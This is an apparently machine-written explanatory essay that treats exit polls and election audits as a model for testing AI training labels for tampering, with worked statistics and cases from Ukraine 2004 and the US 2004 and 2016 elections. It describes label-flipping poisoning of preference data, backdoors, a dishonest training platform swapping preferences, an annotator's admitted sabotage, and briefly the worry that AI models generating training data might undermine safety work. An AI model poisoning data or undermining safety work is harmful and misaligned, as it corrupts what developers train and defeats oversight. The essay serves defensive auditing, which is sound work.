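# Testing a labelled training set for tampering with an independent audit sample: what exit polls and election audits teach

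## Exit polls, labelled training sets and the idea of an independent check

In an exit poll, interviewers stop a sample of voters as they leave the polling station and ask how they voted. News organisations commission most exit polls, to project the winner before officials finish counting and to learn why people voted as they did. Where people distrust the officials who count the votes, observers also compare the poll with the official result and treat a large gap as a possible sign of fraud.

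The same reasoning applies to the data that developers use to train AI systems. Much of that data consists of labelled items, and many people handle the labels. A developer can check whether someone has altered them by having outsiders label a small random sample and comparing the results with the existing labels. Nobody appears to have published such a test of training labels under the name of an exit poll, so the case for applying the idea here relies on analogy and arithmetic, although most parts of the method have been studied separately.

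An exit poll differs from an opinion poll mainly in its timing. Opinion pollsters ask people how they intend to vote, and some of those people later change their minds or stay at home. Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted. For the 2020 US election, they interviewed 7,774 voters at a random sample of 115 polling places. They also telephoned 4,919 early and absentee voters, whom they could not have met at the polling places.

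In a recount, officials count the same ballots again, which catches arithmetic errors and misread ballots. But if someone stuffed the ballot box before the first count, the recount will reproduce the false total. An exit poll is valuable as a check because it does not depend on the ballots. However, pollsters hear only from voters who agree to talk, and must take their word for how they voted.

### What a labelled training set holds

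A labelled training set is a collection of items, each with a label that a model should learn to predict. For example, the item might be a street photograph and the label "pedestrian". Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes how human labelling of this sort let self-driving cars recognise people on the road. The recorded label is the one the set holds for an item, whoever or whatever produced it. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) compares the annotator's task to a web survey. Some questions are factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) and others ask for an opinion (which of these responses is most helpful?).

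Developers of chatbots rely heavily on opinions of that second sort, in the form of preference labels. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, write such a record as (x, y, z, w), where x is the prompt, y and z are the responses, and w is 1 if the annotator prefers y and −1 otherwise. Developers commonly use the records to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score r, on the assumption that

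Pr(w = 1) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that an annotator prefers y. Training moves the scores to fit the labels, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Anyone who reverses w therefore pushes the gap, and in the end the chatbot, the wrong way.

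### The path of one label

The chip company NVIDIA has released a public set of about 40,000 preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the set was made in enough detail to trace a single label from start to finish. The prompt comes from a collection of conversations between real users and chatbots, and two of 17 language models each write a response. Whoever controls this step decides which items exist to be labelled and could slip in their own.

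Next, three to five annotators independently score the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or mark both responses invalid. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA used two vendors to find and manage them. Scale AI handled general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated handled questions in languages other than English. A vendor could instruct its annotators to favour certain responses, or edit their scores before delivery. Vendors can also affect the scores unintentionally. Scale AI's annotators expressed strong preferences more often than Translated's did, and Wang and colleagues suspect that vendor training may be part of the reason.

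The person labelling the data may not be the person the vendor approved. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in which owners of US and European annotator accounts hire people elsewhere to do the work and split the wage with them.

The several scores for each item were then combined into one. NVIDIA's team dropped every item that any annotator had marked invalid. For the rest, they kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the item if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise took the rounded average. If four honest annotators give +2 and a saboteur gives −3, the −3 is discarded as an outlier and the recorded label is +2. To reverse that label, the saboteur would need two allies on the same item, but one "invalid" mark is enough to remove it. Where only three people scored the item, a lone −3 against two scores of +2 also removes it, because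 the scores differ by more than 2 points. A single annotator can therefore remove a clear label far more easily than reverse it, and a removed item leaves no recorded label for anyone to check later.

Other schemes give less protection. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which three workers judged each pair, at one cent a comparison, and the majority decided. Two of the three acting together could therefore have settled the result for any pair.

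Having many labellers gives no protection once their labels have been aggregated, because one insider at the vendor or the developer, or one intruder with permission to edit the file, can change any label. Storage is not always secure. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale AI kept project documents for large clients in public Google Docs, open to anyone with the link and in some cases editable. This is evidence of an opportunity to tamper, but the investigation did not report that anyone had altered a label. The training software could also change labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a dishonest training platform could find the pairs on a chosen topic and swap the preferred and rejected responses just before training.

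Sometimes the annotator is a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled two of the earlier public preference sets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, and Wang and colleagues note its known bias towards its own responses. Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, and has written that in the worst case such models might actively undermine its safety work.

### Tampering, fraud and honest disagreement

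Tampering means deliberately altering labels or items to change what a model learns. Poisoning is tampering that aims to make the trained model misbehave. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguishes attackers who flip labels from those who alter the items but leave every label looking correct. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a set phrase. Nolan (2025) reported research in which 250 documents were enough to plant one. For preference data, Kusaka and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be a malicious annotator who can change only the label. Several research teams have shown experimentally that reversed preference labels can mislead training, according to the review of earlier work in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*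 (2026).

Honest disagreement is a difference between a recorded label and an outsider's label that comes from mistakes, ambiguity or differing judgement, with no intent to manipulate. There is a large grey area between honest disagreement and tampering, where the work is dishonest but not intended to influence the model. For example, someone who clicks at random to collect the fee is cheating the employer but has no view on what the model should learn.

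Most of the documented cases belong in that grey area. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Some of these projects employ more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI in their work. Two of the three said that people had been fired for it, and one contractor admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording and suspiciously quick answers. They are not allowed to use AI detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

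An earlier case concerns Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents describing contributors who submitted gibberish, wrong facts and text from ChatGPT, according to Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Former contractors said many of these contributors still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed the spam before anything reached customers.

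There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage. Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies and said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to damage the training. This anonymous contractor named no company or affected model, and doubted that the sabotage made much difference because so many other people rate the same kind of material. An aggregation rule like NVIDIA's would have discarded many of those votes as outliers. The reporting from 2025 and 2026 therefore includes multiple cases of careless and fraudulent annotation and one confession of sabotage, but no confirmed case of annotators poisoning a deployed model. That may be because people rarely try, because people outside the pipeline rarely check, or both.

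Companies do check their annotators' work internally. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that can monitor its annotators only by examining a sample of their work. Many companies also plant questions with known answers to catch annotators who are not paying attention. These checks work against lazy annotators but do little against an insider who edits the file afterwards, and a dishonest vendor that knows which questions are planted can avoid tampering with them.

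### The statistical vocabulary

An independent check needs a way to decide how much disagreement is too much. In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 preference labels, each either "first response" or "second response", and knows from earlier trusted work that careful outsiders disagree with honest labels on 10% of items. Outsiders now label 100 items drawn at random, without seeing the recorded labels, and disagree with those labels on 17.

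The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that a test is designed to reject. In this case, it is that nobody tampered with the labels and the true rate of disagreement is still 10%. If so, the outsiders should find about 10 disagreements, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one they got. For 17 or more disagreements, it is about 2%. The probability that nobody tampered with the labels is a different number, which also depends on how common tampering is.

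A false alarm is a signal of tampering when there was none. If the outsiders check 100 items and decide in advance to raise the alarm at 16 or more disagreements, they will raise it falsely in 4% of audits of untampered data. Power is the probability that the test signals tampering of a given size when it is present. If someone reverses a random 10% of the labels, the expected rate of disagreement rises to 18%, because the outsiders now disagree with nine-tenths of the reversed labels and still disagree with a tenth of the others. The power is then 74%. If the attacker reverses only 2% of the labels, the expected rate is 11.6% and the power falls to 11%, so an audit of this size will usually miss the tampering.

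A larger sample helps with that because it shrinks sampling error, the variation that comes from the luck of the draw. Increasing the sample from 100 items to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the disagreement rate from 3 percentage points to 0.3. It does not reduce non-sampling error, such as a difference in how people apply the guidelines. Suppose the outsiders read the guidelines a little more strictly than the original annotators did, so that they honestly disagree on 14% of items instead of 10%. With 100 items, the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to about 32%. With 10,000, a false alarm is practically certain, because the sample is large enough to detect the difference in strictness reliably. Exit polls are also subject to non-sampling error. In the British general election of 1992, two exit polls pointed to a parliament with no majority, but the Conservatives kept their majority.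 Later investigations attributed the error partly to differences in how willing each side's voters were to answer.

### The analogy and where it strains

The audit sample is a small random sample of items labelled by people or systems independent of the original pipeline. An audit label is the label they give an item in that sample.

| | Election | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| What the record should reflect | Voters' intentions | Correct labels |
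| The record | Official count | Recorded labels |
| The independent check | Exit poll | Audit labels |
| Who could alter the record | Officials and others with access to ballots or tallies | Annotators, vendors, insiders, outside attackers, AI labellers |
| A typical non-sampling error | One side's voters refuse interviews more often | Auditors read the guidelines differently |

The top row is the weakest because a voter leaving the polling station knows whom she voted for, while many training items have no single correct label. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an engaging story, where nobody can verify that one response is better than another in the way one can check a sum. Two careful people may never agree on such a label, so the null hypothesis has to include the rate at which honest labellers disagree. In the invented case above, the conclusion depended on knowing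 that this rate was 10% and not 14%.

The other strain in the analogy helps the auditor. Because ballots are secret, a pollster can't match a voter's answer to that voter's ballot and has to compare totals, but an auditor can see individual labels. The auditor can therefore either label new items from the same source and compare only the overall shares, as an exit poll does (a fresh-sample design), or relabel items already in the set and compare the two labels for each item (a relabelling design). The choice matters because, as Eckman and colleagues point out, training labels are collected to teach a model patterns, not to estimate a proportion. If an attacker reverses 500 labels in each direction, the overall shares stay the same. A comparison of totals would miss the tampering, while an auditor who relabels individual items has 1,000 altered labels to find.

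## How an exit poll is used to test an official count

An exit poll can test an official count only through its totals. Pollsters estimate each candidate's share of the vote from interviews, and the election commission calculates it from the ballots. The simplest way to compare the two shares is to assume the official one is right and calculate how often a poll would differ from it by at least as much as this one did.

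Call the official share P, and suppose that a share p̂ of k randomly chosen voters say they voted for the candidate. If P is right, the poll share varies around it with a standard error (the standard deviation of a sample share) of √(P(1 − P)/k). The gap, measured in standard errors, is

z = (p̂ − P) / √(P(1 − P)/k).

Chance alone puts z above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of polls. If a candidate officially won 48% of the vote but 52% of 1,000 voters polled say they chose her, the standard error is 1.6 points. That gives a z of 2.5 and a p-value of about 1%. The margin of error in news reports comes from the same formula with P set to one half, where the standard error is largest. ABC News gives it as 1.96 × √(0.25/k), plus an adjustment for "design effects". For 1,000 interviews, the margin is 3.1 points before the adjustment.

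A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for anyone who runs many tests at once. The polling blog Mystery Pollster (2004) notes that pollsters covering 50 US states and the District of Columbia should expect two or three results outside the margin by chance. The US broadcasters' consortium therefore required 99.5% confidence before it projected a winner, which cuts the expected number to about one in every four elections.

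### Why interviewing in clusters widens the margin

The formula assumes that pollsters draw each voter independently from the whole electorate. In practice they pick polling places at random and then voters at each one. The US networks' 2024 exit poll had interviewers at roughly 500 places, according to CNN (2024). People who vote at the same place tend to live near one another and vote alike, so the fortieth interview at a polling place adds less information than the first.

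Edison Research's *National Election Pool Entrance Poll Iowa* (2024) describes a poll at 45 caucus sites with about 40 questionnaires from each, or 1,800 in all. If everyone at a site had supported the same candidate, one questionnaire per site would have been enough, and the whole poll would have been worth 45 interviews. Real sites are more mixed. A standard approximation is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

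where m is the number of interviews per site and ρ is the correlation between the votes of two people at the same site. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the margin. With m = 40 and an invented ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 2.95. The margin grows from 2.3 points to 4.0, and the 1,800 interviews carry as much information as about 610 independent ones.

ρ is unknown before the interviews and differs from question to question. A clustered poll measures the proportion of women well because it is similar at most polling places, but it measures the share of voters from racial minorities badly because they are often concentrated in a few precincts. Two analysts estimated that clustering increased the sampling error of the 1996 US exit polls by 30%. Warren Mitofsky, who directed the 2024 poll's predecessor in 2004, put the increase that year at 50% to 80%,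 depending on the number of precincts sampled in a state, according to Mystery Pollster. In the example with 1,000 interviews, a 50% increase raises the p-value from 1% to 9%, and an 80% increase raises it to 16%.

American pollsters now depend less on polling places. For the 2026 elections, SSRS (2026) combined interviews at polling places with mailed invitations, phone and text interviews, and online panels. The margin of error for such polls still has to be adjusted upward. For its California poll a year earlier, SSRS (2025) expected a margin of error of about 2 points from a sample of 4,000 registered voters, while the formula for a simple random sample gives 1.5.

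### A test for a changed winner

Even a large, well-measured gap does not show that the wrong candidate won. If 70% of voters choose a candidate and someone switches a fifth of her votes, she still wins with 56%. *Effect of influence in voter models* (Paul, Roy and Deb, 2022) presents a test for interference that changes the winner. They call such interference "significant", but "outcome-changing" is clearer, since a gap can be statistically significant even when the winner stays the same.

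Their model has n voters and two candidates. Let p₀ be the share that the official loser would have received without interference, and p′ the share after it. The interference reaches each voter with probability π₀, switches any vote for the official loser and leaves the winner's votes alone, so

p′ = p₀(1 − π₀).

If a candidate's true share p₀ is 55%, switching 10% of that candidate's votes to the opponent leaves 49.5% and changes the winner. In general, the winner changes once the switched fraction π₀ exceeds 1 − 1/(2p₀), which is about 9% for a true share of 55% and 29% for a true share of 70%.

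The one-way switching comes from how Paul and colleagues represent interference. They write a vote as (1,0) or (0,1) and interference as a pair of positive numbers (α, β). Interference turns a vote of (1,0) into (α² + 1, αβ). The vote then counts for the candidate with the larger entry, so it switches if αβ > α² + 1. A vote of (0,1) switches if αβ > β² + 1. The two conditions cannot both hold, because adding them gives (α − β)² + 2 < 0. This is a limit of the model, since a real fraudster could switch votes both ways, and someone editing a file of labels could do the same with labels.

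The null hypothesis is that any interference probably did not change the winner. To make "probably" exact, Paul and colleagues score each vote for the official loser as +1 and each vote for the winner as −1, so that the sign of the average shows who won. With many voters, the averages before and after interference follow a joint normal distribution with means 2p₀ − 1 and 2p′ − 1 and variances proportional to 1/n. From this they calculate η(p₀, p′, n), the probability that the two averages have the same sign, meaning that the winner did not change. The null hypothesis is then that η is at least 0.5, though users of the test can change this critical value.

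Nobody observes p₀ or p′ directly, so the test uses a confidence interval for each:

- from the official count, P ± 2.24 × √(P(1 − P)/n);
- from the exit poll, p̂ ± 2.24 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k).

The multiplier is 2.24 instead of the usual 1.96 because each interval needs about 97.5% confidence for both intervals to be right 95% of the time. Paul and colleagues give even the complete count an interval because they treat the votes as random draws from an underlying level of support. With millions of voters, that interval is tiny.

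The last step is to calculate η for every pair of values in the two intervals and take the highest result. If that result is below 0.5, the test rejects the null hypothesis, because a changed winner is more likely than not even for the pair of values least suggestive of tampering.

The test is simpler for a large electorate. As n grows, the two averages converge to their means, so η approaches 1 if p₀ and p′ are on the same side of one half and 0 if they are on opposite sides. The highest η is then below 0.5 only if the two intervals lie wholly on opposite sides of one half. The official count puts the loser below half, so unless the count was extremely close, the result depends on whether the lower end of the poll's interval is above half. The test is stricter than its nominal 5% level, because the lower end exceeds half in only about 1.3% of polls when the official loser's true share is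 exactly one half.

### Ukraine, November 2004

On 21 November 2004, Ukraine held a presidential run-off between the prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych, and the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The official count gave Yanukovych the victory. Two polling organisations, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology and the Razumkov Center, had run a joint exit poll in which voters marked a form and put it in a sealed box. Paul and colleagues left out people who supported neither candidate and rescaled the rest, which gives these figures for Yushchenko:

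| | Yushchenko's share | Number of voters | Standard error (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll | 54.64% | 22,120 | 0.33 | 53.9% to 55.4% |
| Official count | 48.51% | 29,315,980 | 0.009 | 48.49% to 48.53% |

The intervals lie on opposite sides of one half, and the highest η is practically zero, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. In the simpler test, the poll result is 18 standard errors from the official share. If switched votes explain the whole gap, someone switched 11% of Yushchenko's votes, or about 1.8 million. Switching 8.5% would have been enough to change the winner.

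These intervals are too narrow, though, because they ignore clustering. In *Exit Polling in an Emergent Democracy* (2010), Kharchenko and Paniotto, who designed the poll, count 28,178 completed questionnaires from 460 polling stations. Paul and colleagues' figure of 22,120 is 79% of 28,000, so they seem to have subtracted refusals from a total that already excluded them. That error makes the interval slightly too wide, but clustering has a much larger effect. Kharchenko and Paniotto had allowed for clustering to multiply the margin of error by 1.5, but it multiplied Yushchenko's by 3.5, from 0.6 points to 2.1. (They call this factor the design effect, a term that usually means the ratio of variances, which is the factor's square, about 12.) The 2% margin of error given in UNIAN's *Final results of national exit poll* (2004) was therefore about right.

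With the wider margin, the test's interval for Yushchenko runs from about 52% to 57%, which is still above one half. The gap from the official share is still nearly 6 standard errors, too large for sampling error alone to explain.

Non-sampling error is harder to rule out. Kharchenko and Paniotto estimate the error from refusals as

E = |p₂ − p₁| × (1 − RR),

where p₁ and p₂ are a candidate's support among people who answered and people who did not, and RR is the response rate. With a response rate of 78% and a difference of 10 points, the error is 2.2 points. They allow another 0.7 points for voters whom interviewers could not reach, such as those who voted at home or after interviewing stopped. Together with the sampling margin, that makes 5 points. The official share was 6.3 points below the poll before rescaling, so the discrepancy exceeds the allowance. But Yushchenko's rescaled share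 was only 4.6 points above one half. If every error had run in his favour at full size, his lead could have disappeared.

The errors probably did partly favour Yushchenko. After the Supreme Court annulled the November result, Ukraine voted again on 26 December. The same pollsters gave Yushchenko 55.3%, whereas the Central Election Commission of Ukraine's *Results of voting in Ukraine* gives him 51.99%. Another pollster, Socinform, had him at 58%, according to RFE/RL (2004). On the rescaled figures, the joint poll overstated his share by 3.6 points. Subtracting the same bias from the November poll leaves him at 51%, with an interval that includes 50%, so the test no longer rejects the null hypothesis. But the bias may have been smaller in November, when openly supporting the opposition was risky. In the first round, Kharchenko and Paniotto had found that Yushchenko did better in secret-ballot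 polling than in face-to-face interviews, which suggests that some of his voters were hiding their choice from interviewers.

Other evidence besides the poll supports the case that the November vote was rigged. Investigators found that people had added secretly printed ballots after polling stations closed, and that busloads of voters had travelled between districts, voting repeatedly with absentee forms. In Yanukovych's home region, reported turnout rose from 78% in the first round to nearly 97% in the second, then fell to 84% in the rerun. None of this is vote-switching, so the 11% above measures the size of the gap, not how the fraud was done. An exit poll would also miss some of this fraud, because an interviewer who stops a repeat voter records an ordinary vote.

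Kharchenko and Paniotto conclude that no gap between an exit poll and the official count, however large, entitles pollsters to declare an election falsified. They think a gap that the poll's methods cannot explain is a reason to look for violations, which a court can then judge. A guide from the US aid agency USAID lists exit polls among the ways to assess results, but it describes only parallel vote tabulation, an independent check on how officials add up the votes, as designed to verify results.

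### How many interviews the test needs

Paul and colleagues simulated polls of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 voters in electorates of 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000. They set the official loser's share after interference at 45%, 49% or 49.5%, varied the true share, and ran 200 trials for each combination of electorate and poll size. The test's power depended mainly on the number of interviews and the true share. The size of the electorate hardly mattered once it reached 200,000. They conclude that 20,000 interviews give high power even in a close race.

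The simplified rule explains this pattern because, once the official interval excludes one half, the result depends on the poll and not on the size of the electorate. With 100,000 voters and an official share of 49.5%, the official interval sometimes includes one half, which prevents a rejection however good the poll is.

The test's power with 20,000 interviews depends on how close the race was. If the official loser's true share was 51%, a normal approximation gives a power of 41% with 10,000 interviews, 72% with 20,000 and 99% with 50,000. At a true share of 52%, 10,000 interviews give 96%. These figures assume independent interviews. Because of clustering, the 28,000 interviews in Ukraine gave only as much information as about 2,300 independent ones, and the test could reject the null hypothesis only because Yushchenko's lead in the poll was wide. For an audit sample, too, the number of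 independently chosen items matters much more than the fraction of the training set they make up.

### Any discrepancy, or a changed winner

The one-proportion test and the test for a changed winner can give different results for the same election. The table shows the power of each test, assuming 20,000 independent, honest interviews and a very large electorate, with a 5% significance level for the one-proportion test.

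| Candidate's true share | Share of her votes switched | Official share | Power to detect a discrepancy | Power to detect a changed winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 56% | nearly 100% | does not apply: she still wins |
| 55% | 10% | 49.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50.5% | 2% | 49.5% | 81% | 21% |

In the top row, someone stole a fifth of a candidate's votes without changing the winner, and the test for a changed winner correctly does not reject the null hypothesis. That result might satisfy a court deciding whether to rerun the election, but it would not satisfy a prosecutor. In the bottom row, the fraud decided the election, yet the test usually misses it because the poll is not strong enough evidence that the candidate won more than half the vote. Paul and colleagues found a similar result in the 2016 US data for North Carolina, where the poll differed significantly from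 the count but was too close to one half to show a changed winner. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that the right candidate won a close race.

### The variant without a poll

Paul and colleagues also offer a version for elections without an exit poll. It assumes a probability distribution for π₀, the share of the loser's votes that interference switches. They call this distribution a cost function because they reason that switching more votes costs more and is therefore less likely. They use the distribution and the loser's official share to calculate the loser's expected share before interference, which replaces the poll result.

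Simulations with 100,000 voters compared exponential and beta distributions of varying steepness. Steeper distributions, which assign a lower probability to large-scale interference, produced fewer false alarms but also had less statistical power. A steepness parameter of 30 was chosen for real elections, which implies that interference switches about 3% of the loser's votes on average.

This choice largely determines the result. With their beta distribution, the loser's estimated original share is the official share multiplied by 30/29. In a large electorate, the test therefore signals a changed winner whenever the official loser has between 48.3% and 50%, whether or not anyone interfered. With a parameter of 10 the range starts at 45%, and with 100 it starts at 49.5%. The variant in effect assumes a typical amount of fraud and flags every election close enough for that amount to have changed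 the winner. A developer who assumed a typical rate of tampering instead of drawing an audit sample would likewise learn little about a particular training set.

### What could replace the winner in a training set

A training set has no winner, and nobody appears to have published a definition of outcome-changing interference for labels. At least three definitions are possible, and the election test applies better to some than to others.

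One is the majority label for each item. When several annotators label an item and the majority decides, each item is a small election, and tampering matters if it changes the majority. But the shortcut for large electorates doesn't work with three voters. If 60% of careful people would prefer the first of two responses, two honest panels of three would reach opposite majorities 46% of the time. Even if exactly 60% of outsiders chose the first response, about 120 of them would have to label this one item to bring the lower end of the test's interval up to one half. An auditor can't afford that many labels for every item, and would do better to estimate how often recorded and audit labels differ across many items.

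A class share that triggers a decision is a closer match. For example, a developer might discard any data source in which more than 5% of items are toxic. If a source has 6% and someone relabels a third of its toxic items as harmless, the recorded share falls to 4%. The formula p′ = p₀(1 − π₀) still applies, but the threshold is 5% instead of one half. The test signals outcome-changing tampering if the recorded share is below 5% and the whole audit interval is above it. Only the audit share needs an interval, because the developer can count the recorded labels exactly. But auditors' mistakes matter more here than in a two-way race. If they catch every toxic item but also wrongly mark 1% of harmless items as toxic, a source with a true share of 4.5% will appear to have about 5.5%.

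Developers care most about how the trained model behaves. The equivalent of η would be the probability that a model trained on the recorded labels behaves the same way, on a chosen test, as one trained on untampered labels. No simple formula gives this probability. An election result depends only on the total, with every vote counting equally, whereas a model's behaviour depends on which items carry which labels, on the training method and partly on chance, and some labels affect it far more than others. The developer could estimate the difference in behaviour by training both models, but would need a complete set of untampered labels.

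The effect of tampering on a reward model depends on which labels the attacker reverses. Suppose the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its preference labels, and honest annotators choose the better response 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If an attacker reverses a random 10% of all labels, the labels favour the better response 80% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.4, but the model still ranks the responses correctly. If the attacker instead reverses every label on one topic that makes up 10% of the data, the gap on that topic goes from 2 to −2, and the model scores the worse response higher. A developer who knows only that someone reversed 10% of the labels cannot tell which of these reward models training will produce.

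## When poll and count disagree: the record from disputed elections

An exit poll can differ from the official count by far more than chance would explain even when nobody has altered a vote. How seriously to take such a gap depends on what other evidence showed about earlier gaps. That evidence has supported the poll in some disputed elections and the count in others.

### United States, 2004

In the US presidential election of November 2004, the national exit poll put the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, ahead of President George W. Bush by 51% to 48%, but Bush won the popular vote by 2.5 points. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International, the two firms that ran the poll, published their own inquiry, *Evaluation of Edison/Mitofsky Election System 2004* (2005). They compared the poll with the count at 1,460 precincts, the local districts in which Americans vote, and found that the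 poll overstated Kerry's lead over Bush by an average of 6.5 points, a difference they call the within-precinct error. This is equivalent to overstating his share of the vote by about 3 points.

Chance cannot explain an average error that large. The standard deviation between precincts was 18.2 points, so the standard error of the average was about 0.5 points. The average overstatement was nearly 14 times the standard error.

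Freeman (2004), in *The Unexplained Exit Poll Discrepancy*, had already ruled out chance with much less data. He used the exit poll figures for Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania that CNN's website showed shortly after midnight on election night. In Ohio, 52.1% of the 1,963 voters polled had chosen Kerry, against 48.5% in the count. After adding 30% to the standard error for clustering, Freeman put the probability of so large an overstatement at 0.7%. The probabilities for Florida and Pennsylvania were 1.6% and 1.3%, and multiplying all three gives odds of 662,000 to one against chance. If the standard error is instead raised by 50% to 80%, as Warren Mitofsky estimated, the odds fall to between 70,000 and 8,000 to one, still far too long for chance to explain the discrepancies.

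The multiplication assumes that the three polls were unbiased and independent. A shared bias would make them all miss in the same direction, so the odds are evidence against chance but do not measure the probability of fraud. Freeman himself called fraud "as yet an unfounded conclusion", though one that people had a duty to investigate.

Freeman had those figures only because a computer fault had stopped the pollsters from updating them. Pollsters normally reweight the answers to match the count as it comes in, since their clients want to know how different groups voted. According to Freeman, a university voting project used the reweighted data to show that poll and count agreed, but the reweighting had guaranteed that they would. A label audit would go wrong in the same way if the auditors revised their labels after seeing the recorded ones.

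The pollsters' explanation was differential non-response: Kerry's voters agreed to fill in the questionnaire more often than Bush's did. Suppose that a share p of voters support a candidate, that a fraction r₁ of them respond, and that a fraction r₂ of everyone else responds. The candidate's share in the poll is then

p r₁ / (p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂).

Put another way, refusals multiply the candidate's odds, p/(1 − p), by r₁/r₂. A bigger poll has the same bias, because the formula does not include the number of interviews. In the 2004 poll, 53% of the voters selected took part. Edison Media Research and Mitofsky International calculate that response rates of 56% for Kerry's voters and 50% for Bush's would account for the whole error. In an evenly divided precinct, those rates give Kerry a false lead of 5.7 points, which is less than the full error, so the rates needed are closer to 56.5% and 49.5%,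 a ratio of 1.14.

Auditors who are allowed to skip items can produce the same bias. Suppose 10% of a source's items are toxic, and the auditors skip 20% of the toxic items but only 5% of the harmless ones. Toxic items will then make up 8.6% of their labels instead of 10%. In a fresh sample of 10,000 items, that gap is more than four standard errors, even without tampering.

Several findings support the pollsters' explanation. The overstatement was 5.3 points where interviewers could stand inside the polling place and 12.3 points where officials kept them more than 100 feet away, although only 37 precincts fell into the second group. The response rate dropped from 59% to 43% between the two groups. Someone changing votes in a counting machine would have no reason to change more where the interviewer stood further away. The polls had also overstated the Democrat's lead in each of the four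 previous presidential elections, by 5.0 points in 1992 and by about 2 in the others. At 4.30 pm on election day, while people were still voting, the pollsters warned the television networks to expect large errors in nine states, because the exit polls there disagreed with earlier opinion polls.

Suspicion had centred on touch screens and optical scanners, whose software someone might have altered. The pollsters therefore compared precincts by voting equipment:

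| Equipment | Precincts | Overstatement of Kerry's lead (points) | Overstatement in urban areas (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ballots | 40 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Mechanical voting machines | 118 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Touch screens | 360 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Punch cards | 158 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Optical scanners | 573 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

Polls and counts disagreed no more in precincts with newer equipment than in those with punch cards, and they disagreed most where old mechanical machines were used. Paper ballots look best mainly because rural areas used them, and polls were more accurate there. Only five of the paper-ballot precincts were urban. The comparison is good evidence against large-scale rigging of the newer machines alone. It is weaker evidence against smaller-scale rigging, because the difference between touch screens and punch cards has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and it can't detect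 fraud that affected every type of equipment equally.

The pollsters first offered the non-response explanation within days of the election. Freeman called it a hypothesis because they had inferred the refusals from the gap they were trying to explain. He wanted independent evidence, such as a comparison of poll and count in precincts where nobody doubted the count.

One result in the pollsters' evaluation gives some support to his objection. Response rates were 56% where Kerry won less than a fifth of the vote and 53% where he won more than four-fifths. If Bush's voters had refused more often everywhere, the rates should have been lowest in Bush's strongholds, at about 51%, and highest in Kerry's, at about 55%. This does not refute the explanation, since people in some places are more willing to talk to interviewers. Differential non-response is the better-supported account of the 2004 discrepancy,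 but it remains an inference because nobody knows how the people who refused had voted.

### United States, 2016

Paul and colleagues applied their test for a changed winner to the 2016 presidential election, using a set of polls in which the official winner trailed in five states. The table shows the official loser's share of the two-candidate vote in each of those states. The "lower end" is the bottom of the test's interval for the poll, calculated from the published shares and sample sizes.

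| State | Official loser | Poll | Lower end | Count | Responses | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Clinton | 51.88% | 51.6% | 49.88% | 214,280 | Yes |
| Nevada | Trump | 50.40% | 50.1% | 48.71% | 156,628 | Yes |
| North Carolina | Clinton | 50.11% | 49.9% | 48.09% | 305,032 | No |
| Pennsylvania | Clinton | 51.60% | 51.4% | 49.62% | 342,667 | Yes |
| Wisconsin | Clinton | 52.77% | 52.5% | 49.59% | 192,636 | Yes |

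North Carolina was an exception only because its poll was so close to one half. Its 2.0-point gap between poll and count was the same as in Michigan and Pennsylvania, and larger than in Nevada.

The number of responses is suspiciously large. Nevada's 156,628 would be 15% of everyone who voted for either candidate there. ABC News' *Georgia Exit Poll* (2024) lists 4,382 respondents for the whole state, and the evaluation of the 2004 polls covers 114,559 sampled voters nationwide. The file that Paul and colleagues used is titled "Exit Polls for 2016 U.S. Presidential Election", but they describe it as containing several polls per state, taken at various times, which they pooled on the assumption that no one appeared twice. Exit polls are all taken during voting, so most of the file is probably ordinary opinion polls.

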